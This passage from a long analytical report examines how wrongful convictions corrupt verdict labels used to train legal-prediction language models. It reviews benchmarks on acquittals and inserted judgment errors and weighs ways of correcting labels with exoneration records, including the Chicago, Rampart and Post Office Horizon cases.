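A model trained on verdicts can avoid some of the courts' mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that a "student" model trained by weaker supervisors inherits the errors it can represent and filters out those it can't. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

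Suppose jurors sometimes convict a man because he looks nervous, and the case description never mentions his manner. The model can't connect those convictions to anything in the text, so unless it memorises individual cases, they act like random noise. But if jurors trust confident eyewitnesses too much, and the description mentions the eyewitness, the model can learn to do the same. It could therefore judge guilt better than the courts in some cases and just as badly in others.

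Li and Cai's proofs cover linear learners with a squared-error measure, so they are only a rough guide to large language models. Li and Cai also constructed two situations in which the supervisors' answers and the student's outputs are identical but the right choice of supervisor is the opposite. This suggests that researchers can't tell which of the courts' habits are mistakes unless they know the true answer in some cases.

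### Descriptions that follow the outcome

The examples so far have assumed text that could have been written before the verdict, but most datasets use the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises studies that "predict" a verdict from a judgment that contains it. Removing the sentence with the verdict doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have selected and phrased the facts to support that verdict.

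Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such wording helps a model. They used 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers. Given a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, models predicted whether the claim won, lost or had some other outcome. Their scores were measured by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each outcome and weights the outcomes equally. The best model scored 62.27 out of 100, while legal experts with the same text scored about 51.

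A language model then picked out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Trained without the 200 | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than the experts did, but removing them before training lowered performance by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful information without the giveaways. That is plausible, but the list of phrases is rough. The language model agreed with a law professor on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a type of claim and need not reveal who won. It may also miss subtler wording, so the small drop doesn't prove that the remaining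 text is neutral.

Medvedeva and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by using documents written before the European Court of Human Rights made its decisions. Their models did worse on these documents than on judgment summaries. Watson and colleagues note that some of that drop may have come from relevant information missing from the earlier documents.

This kind of text is especially misleading when the defendant is innocent. If the court believed a false witness, the judgment may state as fact that the defendant broke into the house. A model can then predict the conviction with near certainty, but nothing in the text shows that the conviction is wrong. If the descriptions of the 1,000 invented defendants revealed only the verdict, the model would give convicted defendants a 100% chance of conviction, although only 96.6% of them were guilty. It would give acquitted defendants a 0% chance,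 although 39% of them were guilty.

### Suspects who never stand trial

Verdict datasets also leave out everyone whom police or prosecutors let go. As Jeong and Lee point out, a case reaches court only after investigators have found enough reason to suspect the defendant. Most of the innocent defendants in Gould and colleagues' near misses would not appear in a verdict dataset, because prosecutors or judges dismissed their cases.

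This matters when someone uses the model on a different group. Suppose 90% of people on trial are guilty, and an identification from a line-up is three times as common among the guilty as among the innocent. With perfect labels, a model would correctly learn that a defendant identified from a line-up has a 96% probability of guilt. A detective then uses the model on early suspects, of whom only 30% are guilty. If the identification is just as informative for them, the correct probability is 56%, but the model still gives 96%. Correcting the verdict labels would not fix this, because people who were never tried have no verdicts.

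### The dispute over the right target

One view is that a verdict is the correct label, because only a court has the authority to decide legal guilt. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that a judge can accept only facts that can be proved with evidence in court, and usually settles those facts on reaching the judgment. The rules of proof also deliberately exclude some true information, such as the results of certain illegal searches. A model that used such information might be right about the crime and still reach a conclusion that no court should reach. A researcher who replaces a verdict with a personal opinion about what happened may also just add another unreliable label.

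The opposing view is that a verdict is evidence about something that happened before the trial. Oyen and colleagues use the example of a model trained to detect cancer from doctors' diagnoses. The patient either has cancer or doesn't, whatever the doctor wrote down, and a model that copies a wrong diagnosis is wrong. On this view, the same is true of a robbery trial. Courts accept part of this argument when they clear people after new evidence, because a verdict that defined the truth could never be factually mistaken. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because doctors can often check a diagnosis with a later test, while most convictions leave nothing to test.

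Both views are right for some uses of a model:

| Use | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Advising a client whether to settle or go to trial | The court's outcome |
| Studying whether courts treat similar cases alike | The court's outcome |
| Checking whether a person stands convicted | Current legal status, including later appeals and exonerations |
| Choosing which old convictions to investigate | Factual guilt |
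| Answering whether a convicted person committed the crime | Factual guilt, with the verdict as evidence |
| Helping a judge assess the evidence | Whether the evidence meets the standard of proof |

A defendant deciding whether to accept a plea offer needs to know his chance of conviction, even if he is innocent. If juries often make a mistake that raises this chance, a model that leaves it out would underestimate his risk. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes similar forecasts for civil disputes. They use only documents filed before the outcome, count settlement as a possible result, and cover cases later than those in the training data. About one document in 20 allows a nearly certain forecast, and the results of comparable earlier cases are the strongest signal.

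The same target would not help an organisation find innocent prisoners, because a model that matched every verdict would select none of the 7,482 death sentences for investigation. A useful model would have to classify some convicted people as innocent, and every correct classification of this kind would count as an error against the verdict labels.

A tool for judges should assess whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, so it should favor conviction for the innocent man in the first section's robbery example and acquittal for the guilty woman in the arson example. Verdicts are better training labels for this tool than the truth about the crime would be, because judges and juries were at least trying to apply that standard. But a model that matched every verdict would also repeat the convictions that the evidence didn't justify.

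## Experiments with models on guilt, acquittal and wrong judgments

The best-known Chinese datasets for legal judgment prediction contain no acquittals. In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal language model whose training included 27,000 examples of judgment prediction. They had no real acquittals to test on, so they made artificial ones. The model predicted the right charge in 61.07% of test cases with guilty defendants, but it was wrong in every case with an innocent defendant because it always assigned a charge.

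### Acquittals made by rewriting convictions

They took three collections of Chinese criminal cases, CAIL, ELAM and LeCaRD, and chose half the cases at random. A language model then rewrote the facts of those cases so that the defendant was no longer guilty. The rewriting followed three questions that judges in countries such as China, Germany and Japan ask in order:

1. Did the act meet the legal definition of the crime? One logging offence requires at least 10 cubic metres of felled trees, so the model changed the amount to 3.
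2. Did the defendant have a justification? The model added circumstances such as self-defence.
3. Was the defendant responsible for the act? The model made some defendants too young, for example, or mentally ill at the time.

Five annotators checked random samples over five rounds and corrected cases in which the model had changed too much.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2-7B, a small general-purpose model, to answer the three questions, using 1,120 cases, half of them innocent. It was right in 86.96% of 560 new cases from CAIL, 68% of 500 cases from ELAM and 56.25% of 80 cases from LeCaRD. Half the cases in each test were innocent, so always answering "innocent" would have scored 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on ELAM and LeCaRD to differences in length and style between the collections.

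Jeong and Lee suspect that the rewriting itself is the problem. In one rewritten case, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she stops reacting, and then locks her in because he fears someone might come in and hurt her. A model trained on such stories may learn to recognise odd additions to the text instead of innocence.

To test this, Jeong and Lee trained a similar model on the rewritten cases and ran it on real judgments from South Korea. Its false guilty rate was 9.29% on CAIL, 47.60% on ELAM and 82.93% on the Korean cases. It also called 50.12% of the convicted Korean defendants innocent, so it was more likely to give a guilty verdict to an acquitted defendant than to a convicted one. These rates mean it was right in about 30% of the Korean cases, while always answering "not guilty" would have been right in 62%.

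This is good evidence that the training did not transfer to the Korean cases. The same kind of model without this training had a false guilty rate of 84.49% on those cases, so the training had hardly changed its answers about acquitted defendants. The evidence that artificial wording was the reason is weaker, because the model had trained on Chinese cases and differences between the two legal systems may have contributed.

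### Real acquittals from South Korea

The Korean dataset Natural Innocent contains 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions from courts of first instance. Jeong and Lee chose these courts because their judgments describe the alleged facts in the most detail. They argue that models trained on such texts learn to accept the prosecution's account as fact, a tendency they call guilty bias.

Their method, OBJECTION, needs no further training. It puts the same three questions to a language model and adds a defence lawyer, played by the same model with different instructions:

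1. The model lists the offender, the victim, the act and any evidence of intent. It uses this list only for the first question.
2. The model gives a first answer to the question.
3. Acting as the defence lawyer, the model looks for reasonable doubt and quotes the case text in support.
4. The model answers the question again, with instructions to accept only defence points that fit the facts. If the new answer clears the defendant, the process stops with an acquittal.

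In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards returned to the defendant's home with a knife, cut the defendant and threatened to kill him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes and called the police twice. The man died. The model's first answer was that the force was excessive because the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. Its answer changed to self-defence after it was given a defence argument based on the man's continued struggling and threats to kill the defendant. The argument added no facts. If a false witness had supplied the account, the method would not have corrected it.

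Jeong and Lee first measured the lawyer's effect on 280 guilty and 280 rewritten innocent test cases from CAIL. The share of innocent defendants found guilty fell from 53.21% (149) to 10.71% (30), while the share of guilty defendants found innocent rose from 3.93% (11) to 33.93% (95). Total errors fell from 160 to 125, but most were now false acquittals.

On the real Korean cases, the false guilty rate was 16.69% with the lawyer and 82.93% for the model trained on rewritten cases. The table also gives each method's separation, which is the share of convicted defendants it called guilty minus the share of acquitted defendants it called guilty. Random guessing gives 0 points and a perfect match with the verdicts gives 100.

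| Model and method | False guilty rate | Convicted defendants called innocent | Separation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on rewritten cases | 82.93% | 50.12% | −33 |
| Qwen, three questions only | 84.49% | 9.99% | 6 |
| Qwen, debate | 42.95% | 5.34% | 52 |
| Qwen, defence lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% | 52 |
| Llama, three questions only | 36.73% | 45.08% | 18 |
| Llama, defence lawyer | 46.39% | 19.05% | 35 |
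| Gemma, three questions only | 90.19% | 1.16% | 9 |
| Gemma, defence lawyer | 29.89% | 36.10% | 34 |

The lawyer improved separation for all three models, which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. For Qwen, however, an existing method in which copies of the model debate the case separated the groups equally well. The two methods differ mainly in which errors they make. The lawyer raised Llama's false guilty rate, because Llama had acquitted so readily without it. For GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the rate fell only slightly, from 59.71% to 58.46%.

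Jeong and Lee defend the extra false acquittals by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. In the United States, where prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, the opposite is closer to true. A better argument is that a false conviction does more harm. A milder version of the defence lawyer lets users choose a different balance between the two errors, though its false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 58.84%.

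Some of the false acquittals are also simple mistakes. Qwen labeled 404 convicted defendants innocent, 370 of them at the first question. In about 68% of those 370 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act met the definition of the crime but then answered "no". A more consistent model might avoid many of these errors.

The acquittals differ from typical exonerations. Jeong and Lee found them by searching for keywords, and only 189 of the 1,464 acquittals at the first question came from searches for the phrase "lack of proof". Many of the rest came from searches for issues such as whether an unpaid debt amounted to fraud, the most common charge in the dataset. In such cases, the court often has to decide what the defendant intended or whether the act was a crime, not whether the police caught the wrong person.

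At least some of the descriptions also favour the defence. One acquittal text says that the victim was stronger and more aggressive by nature and attacked first, and that the defendant grappled with him to restrain him. It reads as if written by a court that had accepted self-defence. A model that acquits after reading it may have picked up the court's view instead of finding reason to doubt the prosecution's story.

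Finally, some acquitted people did commit the crime, so even a model that matched all of these courts' acquittals, with a false guilty rate of zero, might not be recognising innocent people.

### Errors inserted into judgments

Another way to test a model is to give it a finished judgment and ask whether anything is wrong with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, built such a test from 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some correct and some with errors that the researchers had inserted. There are six types of error:

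| Part of the judgment | Inserted errors |
|---|---|
| Charge | A similar but wrong charge, or a missing charge |
| Prison term | A term outside the legal range, or one that ignores aggravating or mitigating circumstances |
| Fine | A fine outside a fixed range, or outside a range based on the amount of money involved |

To create a wrong charge, the researchers replaced the court's reasoning and sentence with those from a similar case. In one case, the court had convicted a man of contract fraud for taking deposits and loans under false pretences. The altered judgment convicts him of ordinary fraud instead, and raises his prison term from three years and six months to three years and nine months and his fine from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan.

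Fourteen language models then had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, identify which part was wrong, and correct it. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Detecting an error | Naming the part | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.29% | 93.86% | 72.60% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.03% | 94.75% | 74.10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.40% | 89.36% | 50.86% |
| Farui-Plus (legal model) | 48.12% | 66.38% | 52.65% |
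| LawLLM-7B (legal model) | 26.34% | 39.85% | 31.33% |

The two models built for legal work did worst at detecting errors and identifying which part of a judgment was wrong, and fines based on the amount of money involved were especially hard. The scores for identifying the part are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the required format. On a sample of 150 judgments, human annotators scored 70.10 out of 100 for correction, compared with 53.81 for Qwen3-Max, on a measure that gives each answer category equal weight.

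Li and colleagues left the court's description of the facts unchanged and altered what followed from it, so a careful reader can see that the judgment conflicts with its own facts or with the law. In a false conviction, the mistake is often in the facts themselves and may not be visible in the judgment. The judgment against the innocent man in the first section's robbery example would name the right charge and give a lawful sentence, so a model that found every error in AR-Bench could still accept it as correct.

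The benchmark uses the term "erroneous conviction" for a wrong charge, which could mislead readers who see only the name. The man in the example defrauded people, whichever charge is correct. None of the six error types involves convicting an innocent person, so a high score is evidence that a model can check how a court applied the law, but not whether it convicted the right person.

### Past cases with the wrong outcome

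Wrong verdicts can also affect a model after training. Some systems for legal judgment prediction retrieve similar past cases and include them in the model's input with the new case. If one of those past cases ended in a false conviction, that verdict may influence the model's prediction.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence on decisions about refunds, warranties and similar claims rather than crimes. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded for them. The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. All 65 were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

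In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, because an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for under 2 hours of play and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The model approved the refund in none of six attempts when three similar past cases were recorded as denied, and in all six when the same cases were recorded as approved.

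Across the 65 requests, the approval rates were as follows:

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approval by an average of 41.7 points. But when the past cases showed no decisions, cases whose facts deserved approval lowered approval of the new request by 26.2 points. This may be because the new request looks weak next to stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21 points.

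The recorded decisions had much more influence when the past cases closely resembled the request. In a later run, their influence was 42.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request and 9 points, with a 95% interval that reached zero, when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. The influence was also small for requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases. A single false conviction among loosely related cases might therefore have little effect, but the study did not include criminal cases, which could behave differently.

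Yao and colleagues also flipped some of the decisions in a store of past cases and tested a remedy. With a quarter of the decisions flipped at random, DeepSeek's answers shifted 18.3 points toward the flipped decisions. When the flipped cases were the ones the search ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points. The remedy was to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and show that decision in place of the stored one. This reduced the shift to between −2.0 and 9.8 points. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which also counts the checking model's own mistakes, the estimated reduction was 31–50%, below their target of at least 70%.

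The remedy works when a wrong decision conflicts with the recorded facts and written rules, as a mistaken refund does. It would probably miss a wrongful conviction that is consistent with the facts in the case file.

### Records of people who were later cleared

The correct answers in all these experiments come from a court or from the researchers. Jeong and Lee use the court's verdict. The other tests rely on a rewritten fact, an altered charge or sentence, or a reading of a refund policy. None of the experiments includes known cases in which a court convicted someone on a convincing case file and new evidence later cleared that person.

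A more direct test would give models the trial records of exonerated people and ask whether they had committed the crime. A brief literature search found no published test of this kind, though one may exist. It would need three safeguards:

- The records would have to stop at the verdict. Files from exoneration proceedings contain the evidence that cleared the person, which gives away the answer.
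- The researchers would have to hide names and distinctive details, because a model may have read about a well-known exoneration during training.
- The test would need convicted people whose guilt is well established, or a model could score perfectly by calling everyone innocent. Garrett found too few of them for such a comparison, but Virginia's DNA programme could supply both groups if enough of the trial records survive.

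The closest published work uses models to extract information from exonerees' files, which doesn't require the models to judge anyone's guilt. *Innocence Discovery Lab* (Ibrahim, Dao and Shah, 2024) studies how well language models can do this with documents from Innocence Project New Orleans and the National Registry of Exonerations. The lab is a joint project of the New Orleans group and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). HRDAG's *Using large language models for structured information extraction* describes the files as a valuable record of police conduct that is hard to use because the documents are so numerous and varied.

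Some innocence organisations have tried language models on their own cases. California Western, the law school that hosted the California Innocence Project, reported in *California Innocence Project Embraces AI* that the project began testing CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's technology, in November 2022. Michael Semanchik, then the project's managing attorney, used it to look for inconsistencies in witness statements. In 2023 he told the ABA Journal, for *California Innocence Project harnesses generative AI for work to free wrongfully convicted*, that CoCounsel could not yet judge the strength of new evidence when a claim first arrived. He hoped it eventually would, because the project screened 800 to 1,000 cases a year and could investigate only about 150. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his assessment may be out of date, but the search found no published measurement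 of how well any model screens such claims.

Prosecutors' review units have the same problem. *How AI Could Help Wrongful Conviction Review Cases* (Ikeh, 2025) reports that the Los Angeles unit had received 2,262 requests and denied 1,743 by January 2024. Ikeh, a former law clerk there, proposes a tool called MARTHA, which was still a concept when she wrote. It would summarise files, flag inconsistent testimony, help to pick out claims worth investigating and draft denial letters, and a prosecutor would make every final decision.

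If 1% of the 2,262 applicants, about 23 people, were innocent, and such a tool made errors at the same rates as Qwen with the defence lawyer in the Korean results, it would select about 19 of the innocent applicants and about 700 guilty ones, and reject the other 4 innocent people. Staff would have about two-thirds fewer claims to read. The tool could reject many more innocent people in practice, because those error rates come from people whom courts acquitted, while the files of innocent prisoners contain evidence that persuaded a court to convict.

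Ikeh also proposes training the tool partly on synthetic legal data. The poor transfer from rewritten Chinese cases to real Korean acquittals is a reason to test any such tool on real exonerees' files before using it to help reject a claim.

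## Correcting verdict labels with exoneration data

A researcher who wants labels that record factual guilt could use known exonerations in four ways: change the labels of the exonerated cases, adjust training for an estimated rate of wrong labels, treat all other convictions as unlabeled, or keep the exonerated cases out of training and test the finished model on them. Changing the labels is the simplest, and there is enough data on death sentences to work out how many errors it would remove.

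### Changing the labels of exonerated cases

The 4.1% estimate by Gross and colleagues implies that about 307 of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004 were innocent. Legal proceedings that had begun by the end of 2004 cleared 117 people. If all 117 were innocent, changing their labels to "not guilty" would fix 38% of the errors. About 190 errors would remain, or 2.6% of the other 7,365 labels, down from 4.1%. Across the estimate's 95% interval, the share fixed ranges from 30% to 56%.

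Relabelling can correct only the share of false convictions that end in exoneration, known as the detection probability. If 1% of false felony convictions ended in exoneration, relabelling all of those cases would leave the other 99% mislabelled. The detection probability is highest for death sentences, because no other group of convicted people gets as much attention from lawyers and courts.

Relabelling also requires finding each exonerated person in the dataset. Gross and colleagues had an unusually good list to search, since the Bureau of Justice Statistics tracks every death sentence, but they could match only 108 of the 117 exonerations to people on it. Relabelling only those 108 would leave 199 errors.

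Matching is harder with case law, the published opinions of courts. An entry in the National Registry of Exonerations describes a person and a conviction, while an opinion usually records one appeal, so the researcher has to link them by name, place, crime and date. Each of these can mislead:

- Names repeat. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Watts Cases* (2024), a list of people cleared after one Chicago police scandal, includes a Charles Johnson, a Donald Johnson and two entries for Shaun James. A search by name alone would pull in other people's cases.
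- Some dates are placeholders. If staff know only the year of a conviction, they enter 30 June, and if they know only the month, they enter the 15th, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. A search for the exact date would miss the case.
- One exoneration can cover several verdicts. Subramanyam Vedam and Kerry Max Cook each had two trial convictions for the same murder. The registry gives the date of the first conviction but only the year of the second.

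Many exonerated people have no written opinion in their case to relabel. Garrett found written decisions with reasons for only 133 of the first 200 people cleared by DNA, even though most of the 200 had gone to trial for serious crimes. Guilty pleas usually produce no opinion, so corrections for plea cases are lost unless the dataset includes trial court records.

### Delay

People exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years in prison, but their verdict labels stayed wrong for longer. The National Registry of Exonerations counts years lost only up to release, so it counts none for someone who never went to prison. Cameo Potts pleaded guilty to heroin possession in Chicago in 2004 and got 18 months' probation. The registry reports that Potts was exonerated in 2024 on evidence that corrupt officers had framed the defendant. The label was wrong for 20 years, although the registry may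 count no years lost for Potts.

The delay can be far longer. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal in London quashed the 1976 theft convictions of Christopher Poulter and Kevin Biggs, whose case had involved a corrupt railway police officer, Derek Ridgewell. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Two convictions led by corrupt police officer DS Ridgewell quashed* (2026), neither man had appealed before, because lawyers had told them they had no grounds. Biggs died in 2004. The Commission, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, had already sent the case of their co-defendant, Stephen Simmons, to the court. When one person is exonerated, a researcher could therefore check everyone else convicted of the same crime.

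Because of these delays, a relabelled dataset contains many corrections for old cases and almost none for recent ones. If the text reveals when the trial took place, a model could learn to predict fewer mistakes in recent cases, even if courts make as many now as they did before.

### How relabelling can teach a new error

Exonerations are also concentrated in certain crimes. In the National Registry of Exonerations, murder makes up 39% of cases and drug crimes 17%, while almost all DNA exonerations are for murder or sexual assault. Using exonerations to correct verdict labels can therefore make wrongful convictions look more concentrated in these crimes than they are.

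Suppose courts convict 10,000 people of murder and 10,000 of robbery, and 400 people in each group are innocent. Lawyers clear 30% of the innocent people convicted of murder but only 0.5% of those convicted of robbery.

| | Murder | Robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent people | 400 | 400 |
| Exonerated and relabelled | 120 | 2 |
| Wrong labels left | 280 | 398 |
| Share labelled "not guilty" | 1.2% | 0.02% |

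Before relabelling, every label was "guilty", so a model trained on the data would treat murder and robbery convictions as equally reliable. Relabelling removes 122 errors, but a model trained on the relabelled data would rate a murder conviction as 60 times as likely to be false as a robbery conviction, although the true rates are equal. An innocence organisation that used this model to choose cases would investigate murders, where it already looks hardest, and the resulting exonerations would skew the next version of the data further.

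Relabelling also corrects only false convictions, because there is no registry of wrongful acquittals. The 1,000 invented defendants in the first section include 30 false convictions and 45 wrongful acquittals. Even if exonerations revealed all 30 false convictions, 45 of the 75 errors would remain. The share of "guilty" labels would fall from 88.5% to 85.5%, further from the true 90%. A model trained on the corrected labels would make fewer mistakes about convicted people, but it would underestimate how often defendants overall are guilty.

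### Correcting the training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total loss, the sum of the penalties for answers that disagree with the labels. Loss correction changes the penalties, not the labels, so that the total is on average what it would have been with correct labels.

As before, let *f* be the probability that a court convicts an innocent defendant and *m* the probability that it acquits a guilty one. For any answer the model gives, let *G* be its penalty if the defendant is guilty and *N* its penalty if the defendant is innocent. The corrected penalties are

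for a "guilty" label: ((1 − *f*)*G* − *mN*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

for a "not guilty" label: ((1 − *m*)*N* − *fG*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For the invented defendants, *f* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.05. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the model calls all 1,000 people guilty. Then *G* is 0 and *N* is 1. The corrected penalty is −0.05/0.65, or about −0.077, for each of the 885 "guilty" labels and 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46, for each of the 115 "not guilty" labels. These add up to 100, the number of innocent people the model called guilty, so the correction gives the right total without identifying which labels are wrong. Scoring the model against the raw verdicts would give 115 errors.

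The researcher must know both error rates, and exoneration data provide neither because they don't cover acquitted defendants. A researcher who thought *f* was 20% would calculate 87 errors instead of 100.

Even the right average rate can mislead if the errors follow a pattern. In the invented burglary trials from the section on verdict-matching models, courts convicted 40 of the 65 innocent defendants, all 40 in cases with a confident eyewitness, and acquitted nobody who was guilty. The average *f* is therefore 62%. The table shows what a model would learn from loss correction with that single rate:

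| Evidence | Share labelled guilty | Share truly guilty | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident eyewitness | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Stolen goods in the home | 95% | 95% | 87% |

The correction removes most of the error in the eyewitness cases but introduces an error in the stolen-goods cases, where the labels had been right. Separate rates for each kind of case would make both estimates exact, but those rates are also unknown.

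Loss correction can also fail if the model memorises its training data. The formula assumes that the model's answers depend on the case description and not on the court's mistake. A model that memorised all 1,000 verdicts would be wrong about 75 people, but its corrected total loss would be about −121. Because training lowers this total, it would favour the memorising model over one that relies on the case descriptions. Researchers who use this method need a large dataset, a limit on how closely the model can fit it, or both.

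For a dataset of convictions only, such as the death sentences, a simpler correction is to replace each "guilty" label with a 95.9% probability of guilt. This corrects a model's overconfidence, but it doesn't help the model identify innocent defendants because every defendant gets the same probability.

### Treating other convictions as unlabelled

Most convicted people who have not been exonerated are probably guilty, but nobody has confirmed it case by case. A researcher can therefore label exonerated people "innocent" and leave the rest unlabelled. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the training data contain confirmed examples of one class and unlabelled examples of both.

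The method rests on a simple relation. If *e* is the share of convictions that end in exoneration, *d* the detection probability, and every exonerated person is innocent, then

false conviction rate = *e* / *d*.

For death sentences, *e* is 1.6% and *d* is 38%, which gives a false conviction rate of about 4.1%. Each exoneration represents about 2.6 false convictions, so a researcher could give each exonerated case a weight of 2.6 in training. This example isn't independent evidence for the 4.1%, because the 38% came from the same estimate. The method needs a detection probability from another source.

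Unlike relabelling, this method does not require the model to treat unexonerated convictions as proof of guilt. However, the model still learns from the exonerated cases, which lawyers and investigators did not choose at random. In the murder and robbery example, the detection probability is 30% for murder and 0.5% for robbery, so dividing both exoneration rates by the same number still makes murder convictions look 60 times as unreliable as robbery convictions. To correct this, the researcher would need a separate detection probability for each crime, and probably for each place, period and kind of evidence.

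For most crimes these probabilities are unknown, because an exoneration count depends on both the number of false convictions and the chance of discovering them. Gross and colleagues could separate the two for death sentences by following each prisoner's time on death row, but nobody follows people convicted of robbery this way. The DNA tests in Virginia give an independent estimate only for one set of old cases, mostly sexual assaults.

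The probability of detecting a wrongful conviction can also change quickly. *Exonerations in 2017* (National Registry of Exonerations, 2018) reports that annual exonerations fell from 171 to 139 entirely because one Texas county had largely cleared a backlog of drug cases. A probability calculated from the earlier year would have been wrong for that county a year later.

Very low detection probabilities also make the estimates unstable. With a detection probability of 0.5%, each robbery exoneration stands for 200 false convictions, so if lawyers happened to clear three people instead of two, the estimate would rise from 400 innocent people to 600. For kinds of cases with no exonerations, such as many minor offences, the estimate is zero whatever the detection probability.

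### Many false convictions from one source

Wrongful convictions are easier to detect when many depend on the same dishonest officer, faulty laboratory or faulty computer system. Once someone discovers the fault, courts can review every case that relied on it, including minor ones that no lawyer would have reopened separately. In Tulia, Texas, where an undercover agent had invented cocaine sales, 27 of the 37 people later cleared had pleaded guilty, and most had received probation, fines or short sentences. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Race and Wrongful Convictions* (2017) says that proving innocence in such cases is almost too expensive unless they are handled as a group.

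The National Registry of Exonerations lists group exonerations separately from its main database. Its *48 group exonerations involving at least 37,351 defendants* covers nearly ten times as many people as the main database. Only 374 of the 37,351 also have individual entries in the main database, so a researcher using only that database would miss about 99% of them. Two scandals at Massachusetts drug laboratories account for 32,100 people, none of whom has an individual entry. In one, the chemist Annie Dookhan falsified data and reported results for tests she hadn't done.

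The Chicago cases are much better documented. Police Sergeant Ronald Watts and officers under him planted drugs and weapons on people, whom courts then convicted of possession. The group list includes 188 defendants, all with individual entries, who were convicted between 2003 and 2011 and exonerated between 2016 and 2024. The registry's annual reports give a total of more than 200. A researcher with access to trial-court records could relabel most of these cases by name.

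A model may still have trouble learning anything useful from the corrected labels. The registry compares officers who invent drug cases to forgers, who make a fake look like the real thing. So the description of a framed defendant may be almost identical to that of a guilty one. The model can learn to treat Watts's arrests as unreliable if the text names him, but if the text omits the arresting officer, it may learn only to treat drug cases from Chicago in those years as doubtful, including those of people Watts never met.

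In the drug cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the defendants pleaded guilty before the laboratory tests that later cleared them. The registry's 2024 report gives a figure of nearly 200 people cleared over four years. Its 2025 report, quoted in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*, gives nearly 140, which is closer to the 133 cases that Cassell discussed. These labels are safer to change than those in most group cases, because each laboratory result concerns one defendant's own sample. The main doubt is whether to change the labels of people who thought they were buying real drugs.

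A known fault doesn't always lead to a full review of the cases it affected. In 2002, prosecutors in Dallas dropped pending charges against 20 people whom two officers had apparently framed, and courts reversed the convictions of three people still in prison. The prosecutors did not look for anyone else the officers had helped to convict, because they thought it was up to each defendant to come forward.

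### The risk of clearing a whole group

A shared source gives a reason to doubt every conviction in the group, but it doesn't show that everyone was innocent. An officer who plants drugs on some people may also arrest others who really have them. Officers in the Los Angeles police department's Rampart division planted drugs and guns and lied in their reports, and judges threw out about 156 convictions in 1999 and 2000. The law professor Russell Covey found enough information to examine 87 of these cases. He judged 38 defendants highly likely to be innocent, found evidence of guilt in 27 cases, and considered the other 22 too unclear to classify.

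If all 87 labels were changed to "not guilty", between 27 and 49 of the new labels would be wrong, depending on the unclear cases. If none were changed, between 38 and 60 would be wrong. Changing every label reduces the number of errors only if at least 6 of the 22 unclear defendants were innocent. It would be better to change the labels of the 38 innocent defendants, keep those of the 27 guilty ones and leave out the 22 unclear cases. In Tulia, Covey concluded that all the cleared defendants were innocent, with one or two unlikely exceptions, so changing every label would be right there.

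Researchers often can't do this kind of sorting. Courts tend to dismiss group cases together, and for many of these cases the registry has no record of the facts of the alleged crime, the date of conviction or even the defendant's name.

### The British Post Office convictions

Britain has cleared a group of Post Office convictions by statute. From 1999, Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, which could show money missing when none was. The Post Office prosecuted many people who ran or worked in its branches for theft and false accounting. Its *Overturned Convictions and financial redress* counts 700 convictions in Post Office prosecutions between 1999 and 2015 in which Horizon evidence might have featured. By 28 June 2024, courts had overturned 110 convictions, including 11 in cases brought by other prosecutors.

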